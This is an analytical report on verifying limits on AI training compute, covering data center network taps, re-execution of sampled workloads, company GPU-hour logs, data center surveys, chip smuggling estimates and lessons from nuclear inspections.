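A customer's message to a chatbot would arrive encrypted, and the data center would remove the outer encryption before passing the message to the device. The device would overwrite parts of the header that could carry hidden signals, remove signals hidden in the message's timing, and hash the message's contents. The verifier would receive the hash, and the operator would store the contents. The reply would go through the same process on its way out. Later, the verifier could pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a separate, secure facility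 for checking.

The operator can't leave a message out of this record without bypassing the device, but it can lose the message contents that a hash was computed from. It has to store those contents for as long as the agreement requires, which can take a lot of space. Chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token comes with about 200 bytes of packaging. That adds up to about 200 GB of packaging per billion tokens. If the data center also encrypts its internal traffic, the operator has to keep the keys, because losing one would leave the verifier with valid hashes of unreadable data. Even if the operator lost some contents, the verifier would still know which messages were missing and when they passed through the device.

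The device is designed only to collect evidence. Rerunning the work to check recorded outputs and deciding whether the work was legal would happen elsewhere. The paper specifies the device and estimates its storage needs, but does not report tests of a working device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

Taps at the outer boundary also have a more basic limit when used to verify a rule against training, because they do not directly prevent hidden work inside the data center. They are meant to make it infeasible to get the results out unnoticed. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and a terabyte leaving the building would need a declared explanation. But an operator could train a model and keep it inside, so the record is better evidence that no undeclared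 model left the site than that no training took place. Further taps between the chips could capture the numbers used in the calculations, and Cankaya and colleagues plan to cover these taps in later work.

### Running samples of the work again

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* fits such taps into a complete verification system. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and its stated purpose is to attract corrections. The taps would collect enough evidence to identify every forward pass, the hardware that ran it, and when it ran. The verifier would receive signed hashes and then choose random samples, which machines with no outside connection would rerun.

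Several small devices, ideally from different supply chains, would compute the same hashes and compare results. If an operator switched the monitors off, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. To avoid detection, the operator would have to make the monitors forge plausible hashes.

A missing or mismatched hash can have an innocent cause, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if operators can pass off cheating as malfunction, and that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating. The draft calls for tests to identify common faults and for an agreed series of increasingly intrusive investigations. The tests would also help the verifier estimate how often gaps occur without training. Cankaya leaves open how to design an investigation that both sides would accept.

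Re-execution can expose missing data that numbering and heartbeats cannot. The verifier reruns the declared model on a recorded input and compares the new output with the recorded one. If the original output depended on something missing from the record, such as weights altered by hidden training, the two outputs may not match.

The comparison works only if repeating honest work gives the same result, but AI chips often produce small differences between runs. Software that removes these differences is already in use. The AI company Thinking Machines reportedly estimates that this reduces performance by about 5%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek describes the reduction as minimal. Cankaya and colleagues treat exact replay as a separate problem from their gateway, because any permitted variation in the outputs could carry hidden information.

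The verifier needs to rerun only a small share of the work. If the checking machines have 1% of the data center's computing power and need ten times as much computing power per job because they run code written for other chips, they can check 0.1% of the jobs. An operator who slipped in 3,000 jobs that the record didn't account for would have a 95% chance of being caught at least once. But the unchecked ones could still add up to a forbidden run if each were large enough.

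In 2026, Reuter and colleagues proposed a limit on the size of jobs. They call a workload "compartmentalized" if its traffic can be divided into pairs of inputs and outputs in which the input is below a set size, the output is below another set size, and producing the output from the input takes no more than a set amount of compute. The operator commits to the model's weights and code in advance, so they don't count towards the size of the input.

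Inference fits these limits easily, since a million tokens of text take up only about 2 MB. Training doesn't, because each step starts from the weights and other data that the previous step produced. For Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, this training state would be roughly 10 to 20 TB, or five to ten million times the size of the text. The operator would have to include it in the record for re-execution to work, which would make the input far too large.

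The compute limit is just as restrictive. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so processing a million tokens with a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. If each job were limited to that amount, 3,000 unexplained jobs would use at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP, far below 10^26.

This proposal is attractive partly because the checking could take place on machines the operator trusts, and the verifier would see hashes, sizes and amounts of compute, but not the program. Its weakness is that the argument that no training took place relies on the size of the training state, which engineers might find ways to shrink. One of the designers accepts this but argues that the margin is very wide. That argument is reasonable for known training methods, but it is harder to be confident about methods developed specifically to fit within the limits.

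An operator could also let the chips accumulate results in memory and send out very little. The proposed defence is to wipe the memory regularly and reload only approved data. The verifier can wipe the memory by filling it with random numbers and checking that the machine can return all of them, which leaves no room for anything else.

If each rack of chips could send out only 10 MB a second, a one-terabyte model update would take about 28 hours to leave the rack, so the memory would need wiping more than once a day. In a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 TB unwiped. A 24-hour wipe is much too slow for this purpose, but moving the solid-state drives out of the rack might reduce the time to about 43 minutes, which might be practical.

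### Logs that companies keep themselves

Companies could adopt Dean and Larsen's proposal sooner. Each company would publish a summary of the GPU-hours database described earlier about every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check the summary. This is meant to let a company show that it has moved compute away from "capabilities" research, meaning work that makes AI systems more capable.

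Each entry would give the type of chip and the time. For research jobs, it would also include the owner, code and datasets. For inference, it would include the model, the user's access key, the number of tokens and whether the company later used the results for training. Companies would keep transcripts unless they had promised the customer not to retain any data. For those customers, the auditor would know how much computing took place but could not read the conversations.

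Some entries would refer to others. A research job's entry would list the workloads it started and any AI agent that launched it, while a monitoring job's entry would list the workloads it monitored. These references could help an auditor find deletions, because the remaining entries would still refer to the missing one. A company could avoid detection by deleting a whole group of linked entries or never logging them, so an auditor would still need to check the logged total against an independent count of chips and hours.

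Different kinds of workloads also have to be measured in a common unit. Dean and Larsen propose converting hours on each type of chip into a standard measure, such as equivalent Nvidia H100 hours, and publishing the conversion ratios. An unrealistically low ratio for a new chip would make its share of the work look smaller than it was, even if the log were complete.

The company would then use AI and human reviewers to classify each job. Dean and Larsen admit that "capabilities" is hard to define and has many borderline cases. They put work that benefits both safety and capabilities in the capabilities category, along with all research that does not qualify as non-capabilities work. A company therefore can't improve its figures by describing a project vaguely. The "truthful" rules in Krishnaswamy and colleagues' study of college admissions follow the same principle, that leaving out information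 never helps.

That protection doesn't cover hours with no entry. Dean and Larsen would have companies estimate idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. If a job is missing from the log, its hours could easily be counted as idle. In their example of a company's disclosure, 7% of compute is idle. For the operator with 100,000 chips, 7% of a year's chip-hours could hold about 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost enough for a forbidden run. Independent power readings would be particularly useful here, because idle chips should use much less electricity than busy ones.

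Each public disclosure would include the company's estimation method, an error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also include descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If projects using 10% of that compute were really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. If the share were 1%, the chance would be about 26%. This sampling can reveal false descriptions only among projects that were logged.

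Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a company under pressure would have strong reasons to evade it. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors.

The 6% is Dean and Larsen's estimate for a proposed system, supported by their argument about how auditing could work rather than by measurements from an audit. They say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. A company could test the estimate by asking a separate team to hide some workloads and then measuring how much the auditors missed. The result would depend on how inventive that team was, as with the disguises in the classifier tests.

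Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported spending 15% on capabilities research might really be spending 21%, but it could still be distinguished from one that spends 64%. For the 100,000-chip operator, however, 6% of a year's output is about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is not quite enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but it is enough for one of 5 × 10^25, the lower limit that Baker and colleagues' buffer would set.

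Cankaya would object to relying on shares like these at all. Total training compute, or the split between training and inference, gives little evidence of whether a company used an unapproved model or put an approved one to a forbidden use. Cankaya therefore wants evidence for each piece of work. Such evidence would allow much stricter checks, but Dean and Larsen's scheme requires less new equipment and could give regulators some information while engineers develop the taps.

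### Secrecy, cost and trust in the hardware

More complete records could also be more useful to a spy. According to an objection in War on the Rocks, any increase in assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves more uncertainty about compliance.

The tap systems are designed so that the verifier does not need to see the records. In Cankaya's system, confidential data never leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form, and the checking machines release only results in an agreed format. The operator receives a copy of everything the taps send to the verifier and can confirm that it contains only the expected hashes.

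The checking machines are harder to protect because they have to handle the secret data. If the verifier supplied them and they leaked one kilobit a second, leaking a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years. But they would also leak about 11 MB a day, enough for a great deal of code or a description of a new training method. A leak this slow is therefore a much smaller threat to model weights than to ideas.

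Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this problem. They would let an operator prove that a committed model produced a certain output without disclosing its weights. Their main drawback is the amount of computation they require. In experiments with very small models, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation. Sampling would make this more manageable, since a data center that devoted 0.1% of its compute to proofs could still check about one token in a billion. Each proof could require several thousand times more computation if it also had to cover all the preceding text, and specialists have not settled whether that is necessary. Cankaya treats these proofs as an alternative to use if they mature.

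Cankaya wants the equipment to add less than 10% to the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, using parts already on sale. These are targets for a system that still needs to be built. Besides the taps, the operator would have to pay for storage, repeatable software and the compute used for checking.

The remaining objection is that the monitors also contain chips, which either side might have tampered with. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues (2026), which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They propose avoiding any processor that both sides have to trust. A passive optical splitter, which has no software, divides the light in a fibre so that each side can examine the same signal with its own equipment.

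They take a similar approach to the random numbers that the gateway needs for rewriting message headers. If one side chose these numbers, it could use them to send hidden messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

This reduces the need to trust chips but increases the need for physical security, because someone has to make sure that no cable bypasses the taps and nobody replaces a splitter. Cankaya's draft proposes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cables, the people who enter the building and any suspicious radio or sound signals, with random inspections of other parts. It also acknowledges that a state could secretly practise an attack on a copy of the equipment. The attack would still have to defeat every layer at once, and the state could not be sure that its copy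 matched the real installation exactly.

### Sites without a log

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides an auditor's work into checking that the visible compute follows the claimed allocation and checking that there is no hidden use of compute elsewhere. Better logs mainly help with the first check, but they can also expose some hidden work in a known building, for example if its power use doesn't match its records.

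These record systems don't help with a data center that nobody has identified, because there are no heartbeats or numbered entries from it in which a gap could appear. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared computing resources from the scope of their design. War on the Rocks sets the same condition, suggesting that an agreement could require data centers to produce logs "once identified".

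For hidden sites, the closest equivalent to a numbered log is Shavit's proposed list of chips, compiled using information from the factories. A missing chip would be noticeable, just as the missing entry 103 is in the numbered log.

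## How much computing existing registers and surveys miss

A list of the chips a factory has made will never exactly match the chips a verifier can find. Some chips are broken or switched off, some are in buildings whose owners had no duty to report them, and smugglers have moved others. Before drawing conclusions from a mismatch, the verifier needs to know how large it would be if nobody were hiding anything.

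### Ordinary outages and idle time

A verifier can't say how suspicious a gap in the data is without knowing how often gaps occur for innocent reasons, because that rate is the denominator of the gap's likelihood ratio. The average rate isn't enough, because chips tend to fail together.

Suppose that an average of 500 of the 100,000 chips in the running example, or 0.5% (an invented figure), stop reporting on an ordinary day. If each chip failed independently, the daily number would nearly always be between about 430 and 570, and it would practically never reach 648 by accident. But some servers hold 72 chips each. If every fault stopped a whole server of this size from reporting, the average would still be 500, but at least nine servers (648 chips) would stop reporting on about one day in four. A verifier who knew only the average would mistake such a day for strong evidence of concealment.

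The verifier needs outage records from operators with similar equipment to see how faults cluster. The five disconnected chips studied at Göttingen show how readings disappear, but five failures are too few to estimate the rate for a large fleet. Taking the rate from the operator under scrutiny would also be unwise, because an operator planning to cheat next year could let its sensors fail often this year to make the later gaps look normal. Pooled records from many operators are harder to manipulate.

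Idle time is likely to create a much larger innocent gap than most outages. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI chips and data centers, says that large AI data centers typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. In the previous section's hall, a busy chip used 1 kWh an hour and an idle chip used 0.2 kWh. At those rates, a draw of 60–80% means that chips are idle 25–50% of the time. This estimate is rough because busy chips don't always run at full power.

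Ordinary idle time is therefore several times the share of chip-hours, about 8%, that the 100,000-chip operator would need for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Idle time is common enough that it isn't suspicious in itself, but there is too much of it to accept an operator's reports of it without checking.

### What an empty register means

Governments can also require companies to report. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If a company has no entry in the Commission's records, it may never have trained such a model, it may have trained one that the law didn't require it to report, or it may have broken the law.

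The second possibility arises because the Act applies to models placed on the EU market. A company that trained a large model and sold it only outside the EU might have no obligations to the Commission. The running claim is about whether training happened, so a register of models on the market can't settle it, even if every company obeys the law.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report figures such as their energy and water use, but it exempts those that serve defense or civil protection. A state that wanted to train a model in secret would quite likely use one of these exempt data centers. The reports also give only a building's total consumption, which doesn't show whether the computers inside are training a model.

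An authority that adds up these reports has to distinguish blank fields from reported zeros, as with sensor readings. It can also overstate the response rate by leaving out data centers it doesn't know about. If 80 of 100 known data centers send a report, the response rate appears to be 80%. If another 60 were required to report but were unknown to the authority, the true rate is 50%. Correcting this error requires a list of data centers from a source other than the reports.

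How strongly a missing entry suggests that no large run took place depends on the scope of the law and on compliance with it. If the law covered half of the large runs that companies might undertake, and companies reported 90% of those, the register would list only 45% of large runs, and a missing entry would be weak evidence.

One way to test a register is to estimate how many entries it should have. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will cross various compute thresholds up to 2028. For fixed thresholds such as the EU's, it forecasts that the number of new models will grow every year. For a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year.

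If ten notifications were due and each had an even chance of arriving, the chance of an empty register would be about 1 in 1,000. An empty register would therefore mainly be evidence about the reporting system. The duty may not yet apply, nobody may be enforcing it, or the authority may not publish what it receives. A register with a fixed threshold that gains the same number of entries every year is probably falling further behind the number due. But the verifier in the running example wants to know about one operator, and a forecast of the total can't show whose entry is missing.

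### Finding data centers from the outside

Surveys avoid the problem of compliance because they don't ask owners for anything. Epoch AI's public census of AI data centers covers 96 sites with a combined IT power capacity of 15.1 GW. (IT power is the electricity available to the computers themselves. With cooling and other overheads, the figure is 19.6 GW.)

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most discoveries begin with company announcements, news stories, other databases or social media posts. The researchers first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times, then located them by looking for large areas of cleared land and then for buildings like those they had already identified in Indiana. They find some sites by accident. While searching satellite images of Ohio for one of Meta's sites, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

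Together, outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. Local permits can supply more detail. In the United States, for example, backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which gives at least their number and power.

The researchers estimate a site's computing capacity by counting the cooling units and their fans and calculating how much heat the equipment could remove. They then divide by an allowance for other sources of heat to get the IT power. At a Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the capacity stated in a permit.

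The second step turns IT power into a number of chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power of one chip × overheads)

The overheads cover the rest of the server and the other equipment in the building. This step requires knowing which chips are inside. For most sites, the researchers have to infer that from what the owner was buying, assuming chips go into service about three months after sale. They express the result in H100-equivalents, based on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

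The power estimates are fairly accurate for estimates made from overhead imagery. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. But where the researchers had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it, and they expect 80% of power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger.

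Some errors are much larger. The model estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, and the researchers later learned that they had misidentified the type of cooling equipment. They caught the error because the estimate was so implausible, and an error that produced a plausible estimate would be harder to notice.

The method hardly works at some other sites. Buildings of Amazon's standard design have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

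The census is also likely to miss smaller sites, which Epoch AI describes as those below 100 MW and thinks could add up to a significant amount of compute. A 100 MW site would hold about 124,000 H100-equivalents if it had the same ratio of compute to power as OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 MW of IT power. Such a site would have more compute than the whole operator in the running example and could complete over a dozen forbidden runs in a year.

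All these methods work for data centers whose owners aren't hiding them. Those owners announce their projects, apply for permits and put their cooling equipment on the roof. A state building a secret site could avoid announcements, keep the permits out of public databases and perhaps choose a building with an innocent reason for drawing so much power. A survey would therefore find a smaller share of hidden data centers than of ordinary ones.

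Finding a data center also doesn't establish who uses it. AI companies rent capacity from cloud companies, and the terms for a particular data center are often secret. A verifier could know where every data center is and still not know which ones to count as a given operator's sites.

### Comparing sites with chip sales

A survey can't reveal by itself how much it has missed. For that, Epoch AI compares the compute at its surveyed sites with the total in its database of AI chip sales:

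coverage = compute at surveyed sites / compute of all chips deployed

As of 3 December 2026, the census covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute by its own estimate, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The table gives the implied world totals for every million H100-equivalents in the census.

| Coverage | World total | Outside the census |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 79% | 1.27 million | 0.27 million |
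| 46% | 2.17 million | 1.17 million |
| 30% | 3.33 million | 2.33 million |

The comparison reveals compute that no satellite image has shown, because the sales total includes chips whose location is unknown. It can also overcount working compute, because some of the chips sold may be in a warehouse, in transit or broken.

Most of the missing 54% is not deliberately hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and, with some exceptions, includes only those that began operating in 2024 or later, so an older data center can be absent because nobody tried to add it. A verifier would want to divide the missing 54% into sites that Epoch AI excluded on purpose, sites that it looked for and missed, and chips with no known location. Only the last two categories are failures of the search, and only some of the cases in them would be violations.

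The range from 30% to 79% is very wide for this purpose. At 79% coverage, the compute outside the census is about a quarter of the compute inside it, and at 30% it is more than twice as much. A covert project using 1% of the world's chips would be too small to notice within that uncertainty.

Better site estimates would help only up to a point. If 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 and the errors are independent, the typical error at one site is about 26%. Across 96 sites of equal size, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the total falls to about 2.7%. That is still too large to reveal a missing 1%, even before counting the error in the sales total. A mistake that affects every site in the same direction, such as a wrong allowance for overheads, wouldn't cancel. The two totals may also share mistakes, since the census relies on chip purchase data to estimate what each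 building contains.

A verifier can learn far more from the same subtraction when it can be applied to one company and the chips can be counted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on smuggling to China, describes such a case. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since its founding in 2023. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment at its data centers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, or 37% of the imports.

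A survey of buildings would not have produced that number, because the buildings were known and had chips in them. But the subtraction shows only that the chips weren't in the places Nvidia counted. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at another site. Epoch AI treats the case as uncertain and allows that none of the 50,000 may have reached China.

Counting chips by sales is harder for a country that makes its own, because foreign manufacturers' sales records don't include those chips. Epoch AI's database of chip imports, described on its *Geopolitics of AI* page, therefore combines customs records with data on domestic production. By an estimate on that page, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, China, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

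ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the national total in two ways. One article tries to count every chip that China has obtained by any route, and a companion article estimates how much compute the country needs to train its models and serve its users. If the second figure were clearly larger than the first, the count would have missed some chips. However, more efficient models need fewer chips, so an analyst who underestimates how efficient Chinese engineers have made their models will overestimate demand and find a shortfall that doesn't exist.

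### Estimates of smuggled chips

A smuggled chip is still counted in the world total because its manufacturer recorded the sale, but its recorded location is wrong. For a verifier with a factory list, the number of smuggled chips directly measures how many entries might have the wrong location.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and roughly 3% of the world's. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so it excludes any that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which US rules generally allow.

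The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with chips allegedly diverted on their way to legitimate buyers. Epoch AI added up public cases from indictments and news investigations and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these come from two cases, the Megaspeed chips and an indictment of several employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment explicitly says that servers worth $510 million reached China, but other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

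Allegations can be false and smuggling can go unnoticed, so the total needs correcting in both directions. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what the reports allege is accurate, which reduces the total from 282,000 to about 226,000. It also assumes that about 25% of diverted compute has been reported, and dividing by 0.25 gives about 900,000. The model's median for this method is lower, about 530,000, partly because it makes further deductions for individual cases, such as counting between half and all of the Supermicro servers.

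The 25% detection rate affects the result more than any other input, and it is a judgment. Epoch AI based it partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that fraud is a better comparison than drug smuggling because catching one chip smuggler often reveals earlier shipments. This seems reasonable, but nobody has tested it for chips. The 90% interval for the detection rate is 10% to 80% in the main text, but 10% to 60% in a note. With 226,000 credible chips, a rate of 80% would give a total of about 280,000, and 10% would give about 2.3 million.

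This is the problem of missing data again, because the estimate of the missing cases depends on a guess about how many there are. More indictments wouldn't necessarily help, since they could mean either that smuggling had grown or that the police had become better at finding it.

The second calculation estimates sales inside China, where dealers have to be visible enough to attract customers, by multiplying the number of dealers by the chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, or roughly 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI then scales this up, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

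The two methods start from different points, and their ranges overlap a lot. This gives the estimates only limited support, because ranges this wide were almost certain to overlap and some of the same cases appear in both. Epoch AI combined the methods by averaging their simulated results, giving the diversion method more weight. The resulting interval is narrower than either method's own, which is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent.

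Two earlier estimates also seem to confirm this. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025. The table shows all three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Period | Grunewald and Fist | Zakaria | Epoch AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
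| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI also took much of its market calculation from Grunewald and Fist, so the three estimates support one another less than independent ones would. They differ partly because Epoch AI thinks a larger share of the smuggled chips were recent models, which makes the average chip count for more H100-equivalents.

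### How much a covert project could obtain

Past smuggling took place without a verification agreement. The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, has tried to estimate how much computing a state could divert if it knew such an agreement was coming. The estimate appears in "Covert AI Projects", an online supplement to the group's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that recommends a US-China deal to slow AI development.

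The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This estimate assumes that the United States carries out the recommended policies competently.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The team's median was about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project later. At the speed assumed earlier, even 200,000 H100s could complete about 25 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

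Researchers can estimate some of the relevant quantities from records, such as the number of chips that manufacturers have sold and the number that smugglers have diverted so far. But the conditions attached to the range are matters of judgment. The agreement doesn't exist, so no one has measured how well the United States would enforce it or how skilfully China would evade it, and the number of chips in 2029 is a forecast. Larsen (2026), the scenario's lead author, calls the modelling of covert projects the team's "current best guess" in *Plan A*, a post about further research. He adds that many of the team had different intuitions about it and that they are still substantially uncertain.

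The 0.1–1.4% figure estimates how much computing could be diverted without leaving unambiguous evidence. The amount that could be diverted without raising any suspicion may well be smaller, because a diversion could leave many ambiguous signs, such as a few thousand chips missing from an inventory or a warehouse with an unusually large electricity supply. Each sign would make a violation seem more likely without proving it.

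The AI Futures Project's range looks rather low compared with past smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million chips were smuggled, or about 1.3–7% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so the bottom of its range is close to the top of the AI Futures Project's. The two estimates cover different situations. Smugglers worked for two years against export controls with many loopholes and sold to many separate buyers, whereas a covert project would have one year, face better enforcement, and need to bring its chips together or link them. The lower estimate is optimistic largely because it assumes competent enforcement, so a reader who expects enforcement to stay as it was in 2025 should expect a larger share to go missing.

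Discussions of the scenario include several other figures of about 1%, which are easy to confuse. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, write that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centers that their owners could declare. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives two more figures from the story itself. By the end of the deal's first year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Investigators also can't trace about 1% of chip sales to a final location, because of unrecorded smuggling and decommissioned chips.

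| Figure | What it refers to | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 99% | Compute in large data centers that owners could declare | A claim made for the plan |
| No more than about 1% | Compute that either side might still be hiding after a year | Events in the scenario |
| About 1% | Chip sales that nobody can trace to a final location | Events in the scenario |
| 0.1–1.4% | Compute that China could divert without unambiguous evidence | A model, with an 80% interval |
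| About 1.3–7% | Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | Cases and market reports, with a 90% interval |

In the story, investigators later find half of the untraced 1% in data centers identified from satellite images, and governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who declares the rest. These are proposals for how a search might go, and the numbers are fictional, but the order of work is sensible. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare first, and within a year the accounting extends to anyone holding more than 0.001% of the world's compute, about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Even then, 500 companies just below that threshold could together hold 0.5% of the world's compute.

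The 99% in the plan is much higher than the 46% in Epoch AI's census because the census includes only what a small team found from outside, while the plan relies on owners declaring their purchases and on inspectors checking them. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from declarations. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling such a system "trustless" because each side would still have to trust the other's baseline declarations of compute, as well as the inspectors and their equipment.

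That objection is strongest for chips that were already in use before the agreement. A verifier can watch new chips leave the factory, but has to reconstruct the history of older ones from sales records, customs data and the owners' own accounts. The problem gradually shrinks as old chips wear out and faster ones make them less important.

The AI Futures Project's plan can tolerate some missing chips because it depends on relative speed. In its main storyline, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while roughly 100 million are used openly for AI research. The team argues that the covert project, with 200 times less compute, would fall too far behind to matter. This may be right for a deal meant to stop anyone from racing ahead, although stolen or published algorithms would narrow the gap. The argument doesn't help a verifier who has to state that no training run above 10^26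 FLOP took place, because 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete one in about six days.

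## Missing data in nuclear inspections and test-ban monitoring

Since the 1960s, nuclear inspectors have had to judge whether something forbidden happened in places they could not fully observe. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons don't use their nuclear material to build weapons. These checks, called safeguards, resemble a financial audit. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, and inspectors visit to see whether the material matches.

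### Iraq: two opposite mistakes

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material, most of it at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad, and found none missing. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. They discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the form that bombs need. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha.

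The earlier finding about declared material was correct, but it provided almost no evidence about undeclared nuclear activity in Iraq. The declared material would have passed inspection whether or not Iraq was secretly enriching other uranium, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result was close to 1.

Twelve years later, the US government made the opposite mistake. In January 2003, Hans Blix, who led the UN's search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document recorded only 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, which Blix called unaccounted for. On 5 February, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council that Iraq had a stockpile of at least 100 tons of chemical agent. Nine days later, Blix warned the Council against assuming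 that the unaccounted-for weapons existed, though he didn't rule it out.

After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found some old munitions but no stockpile. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had done so in secret and later couldn't document it well enough to convince inspectors.

How strongly the discrepancy suggested hidden weapons depends on how likely it would have been if Iraq had none. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the discrepancy had a 90% probability if Iraq was hiding weapons. If Iraq had instead destroyed everything and kept careful records, the probability might have been 5%. The discrepancy would then be 18 times as likely if Iraq was hiding weapons, which would raise a 50% suspicion to about 95%. But if Iraq had destroyed the weapons secretly and kept poor records, the probability might have been 70%. The ratio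 would then be only about 1.3, and the suspicion would rise to about 56%. A verifier who assumes that an innocent party would have perfect paperwork can therefore overestimate the evidence of cheating. An AI company that scrapped old chips without recording it would leave the same kind of discrepancy.

### How the IAEA words its conclusions

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program led the IAEA's governing board to approve a model for a further agreement with states, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. States that accept it give inspectors more information and access to more places, including some where the state has declared no nuclear material.

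The IAEA's annual conclusions depend partly on whether a state has an Additional Protocol in force. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states that had one. For 61 others with a protocol, it could reach that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material or activities. For states without a protocol, the IAEA can draw conclusions only about declared material.

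| State's situation | Conclusion about declared material | Conclusion about undeclared material |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | Remained in peaceful activities | No indication of any |
| Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | Remained in peaceful activities | None yet |
| No Additional Protocol | Remained in peaceful activities | None |
| Iran in November 2026 | IAEA cannot rule out diversion | None |

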